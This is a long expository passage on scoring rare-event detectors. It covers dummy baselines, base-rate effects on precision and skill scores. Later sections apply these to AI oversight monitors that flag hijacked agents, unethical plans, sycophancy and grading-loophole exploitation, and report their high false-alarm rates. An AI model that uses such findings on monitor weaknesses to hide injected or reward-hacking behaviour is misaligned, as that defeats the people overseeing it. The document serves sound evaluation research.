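An evaluator can also shuffle the detector's predictions only among windows from the same hour of the day, which keeps their daily pattern and removes everything else. If the shuffled predictions score close to the originals, the detector's score comes mostly from the time of day.

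### Dummy classifiers in software

The popular Python library scikit-learn has several of these predictors built in. scikit-learn's *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier* ignores the input and offers five strategies:

| Strategy | Hard label it returns | Trivial predictor |
|---|---|---|
| most_frequent | The most common label in the training data | Always-null, if events are rare |
| prior (the default) | The same | Always-null, if events are rare |
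| stratified | A random label, in the training proportions | Guessing at the prevalence |
| uniform | A random label, all equally likely | Coin flip |
| constant | A label that the user chooses | Always-event or always-null |

The strategies "prior" and "most_frequent" differ only in their probabilities. The "prior" strategy gives every example the training prevalence as its probability of an event, while "most_frequent" gives them all 0 or all 1.

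The default strategy is a weak baseline for F1. When events are rare, it never raises an alarm, so its F1 is 0 and almost any detector beats it. The "constant" strategy, set to the event label, gives the F1 that a detector must beat. The "stratified" strategy can also mislead, because it copies the class proportions of the training data. If an engineer has balanced the training set so that half of it contains events, this strategy will flag about half of the test set, where only 2% of windows contain events. None of the listed strategies matches the detector's alarm rate, but shuffling the detector's predictions creates such a baseline in one line of code.

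A silent predictor has no true positives and no false positives, so its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. F1 is also undefined if the code computes it from precision and recall. Lipton and colleagues note that computing F1 directly from the counts avoids this. In the running example, a silent predictor's F1 is then 0/200, or zero.

Scoring libraries differ in how they handle precision when a predictor raises no alarms, which leaves precision undefined. By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* returns 0 and issues a warning. Setting its zero_division parameter to 1 gives a silent predictor perfect precision instead. The R package yardstick treats the value as undefined. When it averages precision over several classes, it drops those without alarms and prints a warning, as test output in tidymodels' *class precision* (2025) shows.

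How an evaluation counts undefined precision can change an average a lot. Suppose a detector has a precision of 0.6 on one type of event and 0.5 on another, and never reports a third, so its precision there is undefined. Counting the third as 0 gives an average of 0.37, dropping it gives 0.55, and counting it as 1 gives 0.70. Dropping it or counting it as 1 rewards the detector for ignoring a type of event. In their proof, Pries and colleagues give every undefined score the worst possible value, so that no predictor benefits from having an undefined score. Doing the same, and reporting how often scores were undefined, is a sensible default for evaluations too.

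### How recent papers use trivial predictors

Publishing a trivial predictor's score next to each model's lets readers compare them. *ProtModernBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026) does this for protein models. The first column in each of its charts shows the score of a predictor that always names the most common class. This predictor reaches moderate accuracy on one very unbalanced task, finding the parts of a protein that have no stable shape. On tasks with many classes, its F1 averaged over the classes is very low.

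They also trained each model from random starting weights, without the usual pre-training on large numbers of proteins. On the task about unstable parts, these versions already performed well, and pre-training changed accuracy little. Comparing the models only with the dummy would not have shown this, because testing the effect of one ingredient requires a baseline that lacks only that ingredient.

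In *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026) use dummy predictors to decide which tasks are worth reporting. Their model reads the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with stress and other arousal, and they tested it on tasks such as telling sleep from waking. On each task they ran three dummies: one that always predicts the most common class, one that flips a coin, and one that assigns random labels in the training proportions. (They call the last one "prior", although scikit-learn calls it "stratified".) They reported whichever dummy had the highest balanced accuracy. If no set of features beat it, they concluded that the task wasn't solvable under the conditions of the test and left it out of the main results.

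Leaving tasks on which no model worked out of the main results keeps readers from comparing models on differences that are only noise. It also makes skin conductance look more useful than it is, so the paper reports the omitted tasks in an appendix. Even on the remaining tasks, balanced accuracy rarely exceeded 0.7, compared with an expected 0.5 for each of the dummy predictors.

Many published accuracies come without any such baseline. Klingwort and colleagues analysed 86 accuracy figures from 20 studies that classified satellite and other remote-sensing images. The share of the most common class explained 61% of the variation in accuracy between studies. None of the thirteen other features they examined, including model type and image resolution, improved the analysis once they had accounted for that share. They add that adjusting accuracy for its benchmark is far from common. When a paper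 gives the class shares, readers can at least calculate the accuracy of a detector that never reports an event.

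## Reading precision at the rate events occur in use

The running detector's precision of 0.40 was measured on the test data. If events are rarer in use than in the test, a larger share of its alarms will be false, even if it still distinguishes events from null examples just as well.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

A share π of all examples contain an event, and the detector flags a fraction of them equal to its recall. Correct alarms therefore make up π × recall of all examples. The remaining 1 − π are null, and the detector flags those at its false positive rate. Precision is the share of correct alarms divided by the share of all alarms:

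precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

This applies Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given an event into the chance of an event given an alarm. In the running example, correct alarms are 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2% of windows, and false alarms are 0.98 × 0.0184, or 1.8%. Precision is 1.2 / 3.0 = 0.40, the same as from the counts.

Recall depends only on the events and the false positive rate only on the null examples, so changing the mix of the two leaves both rates alone. Suppose a detector finds 90% of events and flags 1% of null examples. In 100,000 examples it does the following:

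| Prevalence | Events | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Precision / prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 9.1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 48 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 83 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 89 |

As the event rate falls from 10%, the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the examples are already null. The number of correct alarms falls tenfold with each row.

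At least half the alarms will be correct only if the false positive rate is no higher than recall × π / (1 − π), which is roughly recall times prevalence when events are rare. In York's worst May hour, when π is 0.08%, a tornado detector with a recall of 0.90 could raise at most about one false alarm per 1,400 hours without a tornado.

### Gain over chance

Random alarms have a precision of π, so dividing a detector's precision by π gives its gain, the number of times more precise its alarms are than random ones. The gain is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20 for the running detector and about 15 for Finley's tornado forecasts.

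In the table, the gain rises as precision falls. At a prevalence of 0.01%, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, which is too few for someone who has to investigate each alarm at length. The same detector works very well as a first filter, since it cuts 100,000 examples to about 1,000 and keeps nine of the ten events. The gain cannot exceed 1/π, so a detector tested on data where half the examples contain events cannot score above 2. Gains from tests with different prevalences are therefore not comparable.

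Neither precision nor gain counts missed events. In the running example, a detector that raises only one alarm gets the highest possible gain, 50, if that alarm is correct. Precision should therefore be reported with recall, and two detectors are easiest to compare by their precision at the same recall.

*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a detector this way. The detector searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the sea surface and leave faint bands on it, and experts check what it finds. At a threshold of 0.5, an earlier model had a recall of 0.963 but a precision of only 0.192, with 26,472 false alarms among the images the experts had checked. Raising the threshold to 0.80 increased precision to 0.464 and lowered recall to 0.818. A false alarm wastes an expert's time, while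 a miss is less serious because the satellite passes over the same place again twelve days later. The team therefore requires a recall of at least 0.80 and seeks the highest precision that meets this requirement.

### The base-rate fallacy

People often judge an alarm by how good the detector is and forget how rare the event is, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test would find 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flag 9,999 who are healthy, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

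His real subject was software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. In a longer version from August 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he imagines a small office network with a million log records and two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so he divides the day's log into 100,000 pieces of ten records. Two of those pieces contain an intrusion, a prevalence of 0.002%.

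Suppose the software finds both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless piece in 100,000. It then raises about one false alarm a day, and its precision is roughly two thirds. If recall drops to 0.70, precision falls only to 58%. The false positive rate has a much larger effect. Even a rate of one in 1,000 gives the security officer 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is about 2%. At that point, Axelsson writes, "no one will care when the alarm goes off."

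Even at a precision of one half, people may stop responding to alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments with security staff, but he cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

He then compared his requirement with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, between about one in ten and one in a thousand alarms would be correct in his scenario. A few detectors came close to the requirement, but he doubted that their results would necessarily hold on real networks. He says that the frequencies in his scenario are assumptions. A site with more attacks could tolerate more false alarms, but his argument depends only on attacks being very rare, which is hard to dispute for most sites.

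People can choose a better measure and still commit the base-rate fallacy. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists the fallacy separately from the use of unsuitable measures because it lies in how people interpret a result. A buyer who sees a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 1% may expect most alarms to be real. Both figures can be correct and most alarms still false if events are rare enough.

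### Test sets with too many events

Precision from a test set is misleading if the set contains a larger share of events than the data the detector will be used on. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) explains that researchers create such sets when they keep every event, because events are scarce, and discard most of the null examples. Often they have little choice. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, a test set with 100 patients at the natural rate would need about a million healthy people, all correctly labelled.

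In the running example, an evaluator could balance the test by keeping the 200 event windows and a random 200 of the 9,800 null windows. The detector still finds 120 events but raises an average of about 3.7 false alarms. Its precision rises from 0.40 to 0.97 and its F1 from 0.48 to 0.74.

The simplest correction is to put the balanced test's recall and false positive rate into Bayes' rule with the expected prevalence. Alternatively, the evaluator can undo the sampling. Only one null window in 49 stayed in the test, so each false alarm should count 49 times, and 3.7 × 49 recovers the original 180. For a test set with prevalence p and a real prevalence of π, Brabec and Machlica give a general version that multiplies the true positives by π / p and the false positives by (1 − π) / (1 − p) before calculating precision. These methods all give the same precision, which can be combined with the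 unchanged recall to calculate F1.

The real prevalence is often unknown or varies from place to place. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020), Brabec, Komárek and colleagues recommend plotting precision over a range of prevalences, so that readers can find the precision at their own prevalence.

They also advise against discarding examples to make a test set match the real rate. In one experiment, an image classifier looked for agama lizards, which appeared in 0.1% of a large set of photographs. To estimate its performance if agamas appeared in 1% of photographs, they recalculated precision from the full set and also made thirty smaller sets by randomly discarding photographs without agamas. The results from the smaller sets varied widely because having fewer photographs without agamas made the estimate of the false positive rate noisier.

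Evaluations of AI agents often have this problem. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads, and several research groups have built detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the agent's actions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacking or anomalous behaviour. In test sets that also contained normal behaviour, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples. None of the evaluations varied that share to see how the detectors would perform when attacks were rarer.

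### When the null examples differ

Correcting for prevalence changes the proportion of null examples but not their content, so the corrected precision is right only if null examples in use cause false alarms as often as those in the test.

Abbasi and colleagues tested one of their own detectors on a common measure of how well it ranks attacked sessions above harmless ones. It scored 0.879, where chance is 0.5. But if 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. They then varied the share of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. With the same detector, threshold and attack rate, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117, or from about 25 to 8 false alarms for every correct one. An evaluator who doesn't know what the harmless sessions will look like should therefore give a range for precision.

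The wave detectors are a rare case in which a team published precision both on balanced data and in use. The earlier model's precision was 0.794 with equal numbers of wave and non-wave images, but 0.192 in operation, where about 5% of images show a wave. Its balanced precision and recall imply that it flagged about 25% of the images without waves. With that rate, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 0.17 at 5% prevalence, so the change in prevalence is enough to explain the fall.

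Even after adjustment for prevalence, the replacement model's test precision was higher than its precision in use. It was 0.996 on balanced data and 0.927 at a prevalence of 5%, and Pinelo and colleagues had publicly committed to comparing the 5% figure with real use. After five weeks of operation, precision was 0.794 and recall had dropped from 0.827 to 0.669.

Prevalence cannot explain this shortfall. Nearly 19% of the images that experts checked in those weeks showed waves, and at that rate the test results imply a precision of 0.98. The published figures imply that the model flagged about 4% of the checked images without waves, compared with 0.34% in the test. Some of that increase may come from the review queue, which favours images that the model scores highly, so experts see a disproportionate share of its mistakes. But the model had also become worse at ranking wave images above the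 rest, and the team concludes that it does distinguish them less well on live data.

Once a detector is running, people can estimate its precision by checking a random sample of its alarms. This requires no assumption about prevalence or the null examples. They cannot estimate recall this way, because missed events raise no alarm.

### Monitors for AI misbehaviour

Developers increasingly use one language model to watch another for misbehaviour, and researchers have begun to score these monitors at realistic rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from the early, harmless-looking steps of a plan that it will end in something unethical. In one plan, a professor sets up a fair-looking grading process and later uses it to raise the grades of chosen students, but the monitor sees only the setup. Each such plan is paired with an ethical one for the same task, so half the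 test examples are events.

Besides F1 on this balanced set, the paper reports precision at a prevalence of 8%, calculated with Bayes' rule. To show why, it describes a monitor that catches 90% of malicious requests and passes 90% of harmless ones. If 8 of 100 requests were malicious, the monitor would flag about 7 of them and about 9 harmless ones, for a precision of 44%.

*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70% at the 8% rate. None of the seven models in its main comparison meets both conditions. Five of them show the pattern:

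| Monitor | F1 on balanced test | Miss rate | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 0.349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 0.445 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 0.896 |

Some of the failures are narrow, and newer models may well pass. The larger Qwen model misses the first condition by less than two points, and GPT-5.4 meets both conditions on the plans set in universities.

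Gemma3-27B has the best F1 in the table, but at 8% prevalence about two thirds of its alarms would be false. Its F1 would then be roughly 0.50, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5.4, which reverses their ranking. A developer who chose between them by F1 on a balanced test would have picked the monitor with far more false alarms. Brabec and colleagues warn that which of two detectors has the higher F1 can depend on prevalence.

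In four of the five subject areas, Gemma3-4B, a smaller model, flagged nearly every plan, so it missed almost no unethical ones. With 8% of plans unethical, its precision was 0.080, the same as random alarms would get. Its F1 on the balanced test was still 0.667, the baseline score for flagging everything when half the plans are unethical.

The 8% is the approximate share of people's requests to chatbots that are malicious. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which AI systems misbehave and uses it as the closest available substitute. For comparison, severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of real coding sessions. At that rate, the larger Qwen model's precision would fall from 0.89 to about 0.64, below the paper's limit.

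GPT-5.4's perfect precision means that it raised no false alarms on the ethical plans in the test, but a finite test cannot show that its true false-alarm rate is zero. If the model wrongly flagged one ethical plan in 200, its precision would be 0.92 at a prevalence of 8% and 0.12 at 0.1%.

The false positive rate must also refer to the same unit as the prevalence. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor, examines each of an agent's actions and flags the whole session if any action looks suspicious. If such a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, a harmless session of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with an open model and calculated a precision of 0.096 for whole sessions at a 2% attack rate.

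In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 responses, half of which contained misbehaviour such as insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong answer, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded. They report the miss rate (one minus recall) and the false positive rate, which they call the "false alarm rate".

These two rates are all that Bayes' rule needs besides a prevalence, so they make a good worked exercise. Take Gemini-2.5-Flash, which missed 15% of the misbehaviour and flagged 36% of the harmless responses. Among 10,000 responses, 100 of them bad, it would catch 85 and wrongly flag 3,564. Its precision would be 85 / 3,649, or 2.3%. In the table, the miss and false alarm rates come from Yang and colleagues, and the precisions are the results of the exercise:

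| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 50% | At 8% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.15 | 0.36 | 70.2% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 66.9% | 15.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.32 | 66.7% | 14.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 64.2% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, asked to quote evidence | 0.07 | 0.58 | 61.6% | 12.2% | 1.6% |

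At a prevalence of 1%, all five monitors are only about twice as precise as random flagging. Asking Gemini to quote evidence for its verdict halves its misses, but it also flags many more harmless responses, so its precision drops. The benchmark includes better monitors, some of which raise far fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to find insecure code. It missed almost none and flagged only 3% of the harmless programs. If 1% of programs were insecure, its precision would still be only 25%.

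Precision in ordinary use could be higher than the exercise suggests. Every harmless response in the test answers a task on which another response misbehaved, and many of the tasks contain bait, such as a wrong hint or a bonus for finishing today. Routine work would probably set off fewer false alarms. But for half its alarms to be correct at a prevalence of 1% and its current recall of 0.85, Gemini-2.5-Flash would have to flag no more than 0.86% of harmless responses, down from 36%.

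## Choosing one score that gives trivial predictors nothing

People choosing between detectors, or between thresholds for one detector, usually want a single number to rank them by. Accuracy, recall and F1 are risky choices because a random predictor can improve them by changing its alarm rate. Scores with a constant baseline avoid this problem, but which detector ranks best can still depend on the score used, because these scores weight misses and false alarms differently.

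### The constant-baseline property

*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) defines this property exactly. A score has a constant baseline if alarms placed at random receive the same average score for every number of alarms and every set of true labels.

Balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation and Cohen's kappa have the property, but accuracy and F1 don't, as the earlier table of expected scores showed. The Jaccard coefficient, TP / (TP + FP + FN), also lacks it. Precision does too, because random alarms have an expected precision of π, which differs between tests.

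A score without a constant baseline can rank a useful detector below a useless one. Suppose a detector in the running example raises only 20 alarms, 4 of them correct. Its alarms are ten times as precise as random ones, but its F1 is 0.036, lower than the 0.039 from flagging every window. Its Matthews correlation is 0.058, compared with zero for random alarms.

The definition excludes predictors that give every example the same label, because if all the true labels were null, the always-null predictor would be perfect and should get the top score, not the baseline. When the test contains both classes, the exclusion makes little difference. The always-null predictor then gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a kappa of zero, the same as random alarms. Its Matthews correlation is 0/0, which Gösgens and colleagues recommend counting as zero.

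### Four scores on the running example

| Score | Formula | Detector | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.791 | 0.5 |
| Youden's J | recall + specificity − 1 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.477 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy) | 0.467 | 0 |

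*Youden's J* is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two scores always rank detectors in the same order. *J* also equals recall minus the false positive rate, here 0.600 − 0.018 = 0.582.

Kappa's formula uses the accuracy of the rate-matched random predictor, 95.1%, as its chance accuracy. A perfect detector would score 4.9 points higher. The real detector's accuracy is 97.4%, which is 2.3 points above chance, or 47% of the possible gain.

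The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the true and predicted labels, with both written as zeros and ones. For any detector better than chance, it equals the geometric mean of J and *markedness*, which is precision minus the share of unflagged windows that contain an event. In the running example, markedness is 0.400 − 0.008 = 0.392, so the Matthews correlation is √(0.582 × 0.392) = 0.477. Low precision therefore lowers the Matthews correlation even when J is high.

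### Why no score can have every good property

A score with a constant baseline cannot behave like a distance. Distances are useful when the reference labels contain mistakes. The error rate, which is one minus accuracy, is a distance. If a detector disagrees with the reference labels on 2.6% of windows, and those labels are wrong on 1%, the detector's true error rate must lie between 1.6% and 3.6%. This follows from the *triangle inequality*, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

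Gösgens and colleagues proved that no score can have a constant baseline, become a distance when subtracted from its maximum, and also be *monotone*. A monotone score rises whenever someone corrects a wrong label, except when the true labels or the predicted labels are all the same.

The proof needs only one event among n windows. Let c be the score for perfect labels, x the score for one alarm in the wrong place, y the score for two alarms of which one is right, and z the score for two alarms that are both wrong. A single random alarm finds the event with probability 1/n, and two random alarms find it with probability 2/n. A constant baseline makes their average scores equal:

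c/n + (n − 1)x/n = 2y/n + (n − 2)z/n

Multiplying by n and rearranging gives

2y − c = (n − 1)x − (n − 2)z

Now take three labellings. The first marks only window 1, the second marks only window 2, and the third marks both. The distance between the first two is c − x, and each is at a distance of c − y from the third. By the triangle inequality, c − x is at most 2(c − y), so 2y − c is at most x. Substituting this into the equation above gives

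(n − 1)x − (n − 2)z ≤ x, and therefore x ≤ z

So two false alarms score at least as well as one. But removing one of the two corrects a label, which must raise a monotone score, so no score can have all three properties.

A score should not fall when a detector improves, so the choice is between the other two properties, having a constant baseline and being a true distance. For most evaluations, the constant baseline matters more. If the reference labels are doubtful, Gösgens and colleagues suggest using the arccosine of the Matthews correlation, which is an angle. This angle is a true distance, and random alarms average very close to 90 degrees. The detector in the running example is at about 61 degrees, and a perfect one would be at zero.

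### How often the scores disagree

Gösgens and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score affects decisions in a working system, the weather service run by the Russian technology company Yandex. The service's model estimates the probability of rain or snow at a given place from ten minutes to two hours ahead. The researchers used six different thresholds to turn these probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts, recorded the results for 12 days, and counted how often two scores ranked a pair of thresholds differently.

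| Scores compared | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and balanced accuracy | 96.5% |
| Balanced accuracy and kappa | 58.9% |
| Balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation | 52.0% |
| Accuracy and Matthews correlation | 44.3% |
| Kappa and Matthews correlation | 6.7% |
| F1 and Matthews correlation | 3.4% |

Accuracy was usually better at high thresholds, which produce few alarms, and balanced accuracy was usually better at low ones, because balanced accuracy gives more weight to misses. In the running example, one more miss lowers balanced accuracy by 1/400, because there are 200 events and recall makes up half the score. One more false alarm lowers it by only 1/19,600. A miss therefore lowers balanced accuracy as much as 49 false alarms do, or (1 − π) / π false alarms in general. Accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

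The test compared thresholds for a single model, where differences in weighting matter most, so separate models might produce fewer disagreements. Still, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation disagreed more than half the time, although both have a constant baseline. F1 doesn't have one, yet it nearly always agreed with the Matthews correlation. A constant baseline helps to tell a weak detector from chance, but it doesn't show which of two working detectors is better.

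### Skill scores for Finley's forecasts

Weather forecasters had most of these scores long before machine learning existed. In 1884, Peirce responded to Finley's tornado forecasts by proposing recall minus the false positive rate, now called the *Peirce skill score*. It is the same as J, which the statistician William Youden published in 1950. The *Heidke skill score*, which goes back to Doolittle, is the same as the kappa that Jacob Cohen published in 1960.

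Gilbert's first proposal was the Jaccard coefficient, which forecasters call the threat score. His second, the *Gilbert skill score*, subtracts the hits expected by chance from its numerator and denominator. Finley issued 100 tornado forecasts, and a tornado occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so chance would give 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. The Gilbert skill score is then (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

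The table gives all these scores for Finley's real forecasts and for some altered versions:

| Forecasts | Accuracy | Threat score | Gilbert | Peirce | Heidke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued | 96.6% | 0.228 | 0.216 | 0.523 | 0.355 |
| Half the tornado forecasts dropped at random | 97.4% | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| Twice as many false alarms | 94.0% | 0.144 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.229 |
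| Never a tornado | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always a tornado | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping half the tornado forecasts at random improves accuracy but lowers every other score. Doubling the false alarms from 72 to 144 cuts precision from 0.28 to 0.16 and lowers the Heidke score by about a third. The Peirce score barely changes, because the extra alarms are few compared with the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. Stephenson calls this a weakness of the Peirce score.

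Readers who look up these figures should check the definitions. Stephenson calls the plain threat score the "Gilbert skill score", and his table gives the Heidke score as 0.365, although the counts give 0.355. CAWCR explains Finley's *odds ratio* of 45 as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, but those odds were 28 to 72. The ratio means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a tornado forecast as after a forecast of none.

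### Equitability

Forecasters use the term *equitability* for a property similar to the constant baseline. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) traces the term to a 1992 paper by Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy, which set two requirements. All random forecasts, including those that never change, must have the same expected score. The score must also be a weighted sum of the four counts, with weights that depend only on the prevalence. Gandin and Murphy showed that only the Peirce score, or a rescaled version of it, meets both requirements.

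Hogan and colleagues keep the first requirement and drop the second, which they found hard to justify. The Heidke score then also qualifies, but the Gilbert score still doesn't, even though many forecasters call it the "equitable threat score".

Suppose an event occurs on two of four days and a forecaster picks two days at random. The forecaster has a 1/6 probability of picking both event days, 1/6 of picking neither, and 4/6 of picking exactly one, which is the number expected by chance.

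| Hits | Probability | Peirce | Gilbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/6 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Average | | 0 | 1/9 |

Random guessing averages zero on the Peirce score because good and bad luck cancel out, but it averages above zero on the Gilbert score because good luck raises that score more than bad luck lowers it. Putting the average number of hits into the Gilbert formula gives exactly zero, and Hogan and colleagues suspect that this shortcut led people to call the score equitable.

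This hardly matters for a single large test. The average score for random forecasts drops below 0.01 with more than about 30 forecasts and is 0.0001 for a test like Finley's. The Gilbert score equals Heidke / (2 − Heidke), so the two scores always rank detectors in the same order.

Other scores need far more data before random forecasts average close to zero. The *odds ratio skill score*, (TP × TN − FP × FN) / (TP × TN + FP × FN), should also be zero for random forecasts. But with 1,000 forecasts and a prevalence of 2%, random forecasts that predict the event as often as it occurs average about −0.5. It takes more than roughly 25,000 forecasts to bring that average within 0.01 of zero. Hogan and colleagues' rule of thumb is to require at least ten hits expected by chance. The running example, with 10,000 windows, has only six.

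They also point out that equitability stops a forecaster with no skill from gaining by predicting events more or less often, but doesn't guarantee the same for a forecaster with some skill.

### When the event itself becomes rarer

Many scores shrink towards zero as the events being forecast become more extreme. In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson compared six years of rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland, 6,266 six-hour forecasts in all, with rain gauge readings. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, recall and the false positive rate both fell towards zero, and so did the Peirce score, which is the difference between them.

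This differs from sensitivity to prevalence. If the same kind of event merely becomes less frequent, recall and the false positive rate don't change, so neither does the Peirce score. A downpour is a different kind of event from a shower, and it is harder to forecast at the right place and time.

Ferro and Stephenson propose scores based on how quickly recall falls compared with the false positive rate. The simplest is the *extremal dependence index*:

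EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

Here H is recall and F is the false positive rate. The index is zero when the two are equal, as they are for random alarms. Suppose a forecast has a recall of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.01 for heavy rain, but a recall of 0.01 and a false positive rate of 0.0001 for extreme rain. Its Peirce score falls from 0.09 to 0.01, while its EDI is 1/3 both times. The running detector has an EDI of 0.77.

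The index is useful for following one forecasting system from common events to extreme ones. It is unreliable when a detector raises very few alarms, because the index approaches 1 as the false positive rate approaches zero, even if the detector misses nearly every event.

### The dispute over balanced accuracy

Developers often compare AI models by how frequently each one does something, such as breaking a safety rule. A *judge*, usually another language model, labels each response, and the developers compare the share of each model's responses that it flags. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy is the right score for choosing the judge.

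Their argument starts from how a judge distorts prevalence. If a share x of a model's responses are violations, the share that the judge flags is

recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x) = false positive rate + J × x

J is therefore the slope of measured prevalence against true prevalence, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference between two models. If their true prevalences differ by 5 percentage points, a judge with a J of 0.6 will measure an average difference of 3 points.

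Collot and colleagues then compare two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of them violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, while Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. A judge that never flagged anything would be more accurate than either, at 91.7%. Collot and colleagues conclude that Judge A is the better choice for comparing models.

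The slope doesn't account for noise. Judge A shows a bigger difference between models, but it also flags more responses, so its measured shares vary more from sample to sample. Suppose two models have true violation rates of 10% and 5%, and each judge labels 1,000 responses from each model. On average, Judge A would show a gap of 3.1 points and Judge B a gap of 2.5 points. Each gap is 1.7 times its standard error, so the two judges would be equally good at telling which model is worse.

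In the second example, the case for balanced accuracy is weaker still. The first judge has a recall of 0.25 and a false positive rate of 2.5%, and the second has a recall of 0.20 and no false alarms. The first judge has slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 0.61 against 0.60. But when the judges compare the same two models, the gap between the models would be 1.3 standard errors with the first judge and 1.8 with the second. The first judge would need about twice as many responses to give equally clear results.

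When models differ only slightly, the ratio of the measured gap to its noise is proportional to the Matthews correlation, calculated at the prevalence of violations in those models' responses. The Matthews correlation is therefore the better guide when responses are limited. J is the right score for predicting the size of the measured gap, and it doesn't depend on how many violations the labelled set contains.

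Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated contests, each with three judges and five models. They chose a judge by each of four scores and checked whether it was the one that ranked the models best:

| Score used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| F1 averaged over both classes | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
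| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy clearly beats the other three, but the simulation didn't include the Matthews correlation or kappa. It also drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than chance. Real candidates are seldom that bad, so its advantage might be smaller among them. The paper is also inconsistent about sample sizes, giving 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples in the main text but 2,000 of each in the appendix.

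Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. A judge that grades models from its own family more leniently would distort the comparison, regardless of its balanced accuracy.

When people have to act on individual alarms, balanced accuracy can be badly misleading. Take a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5%:

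| Prevalence | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 0.925 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 66.7% |
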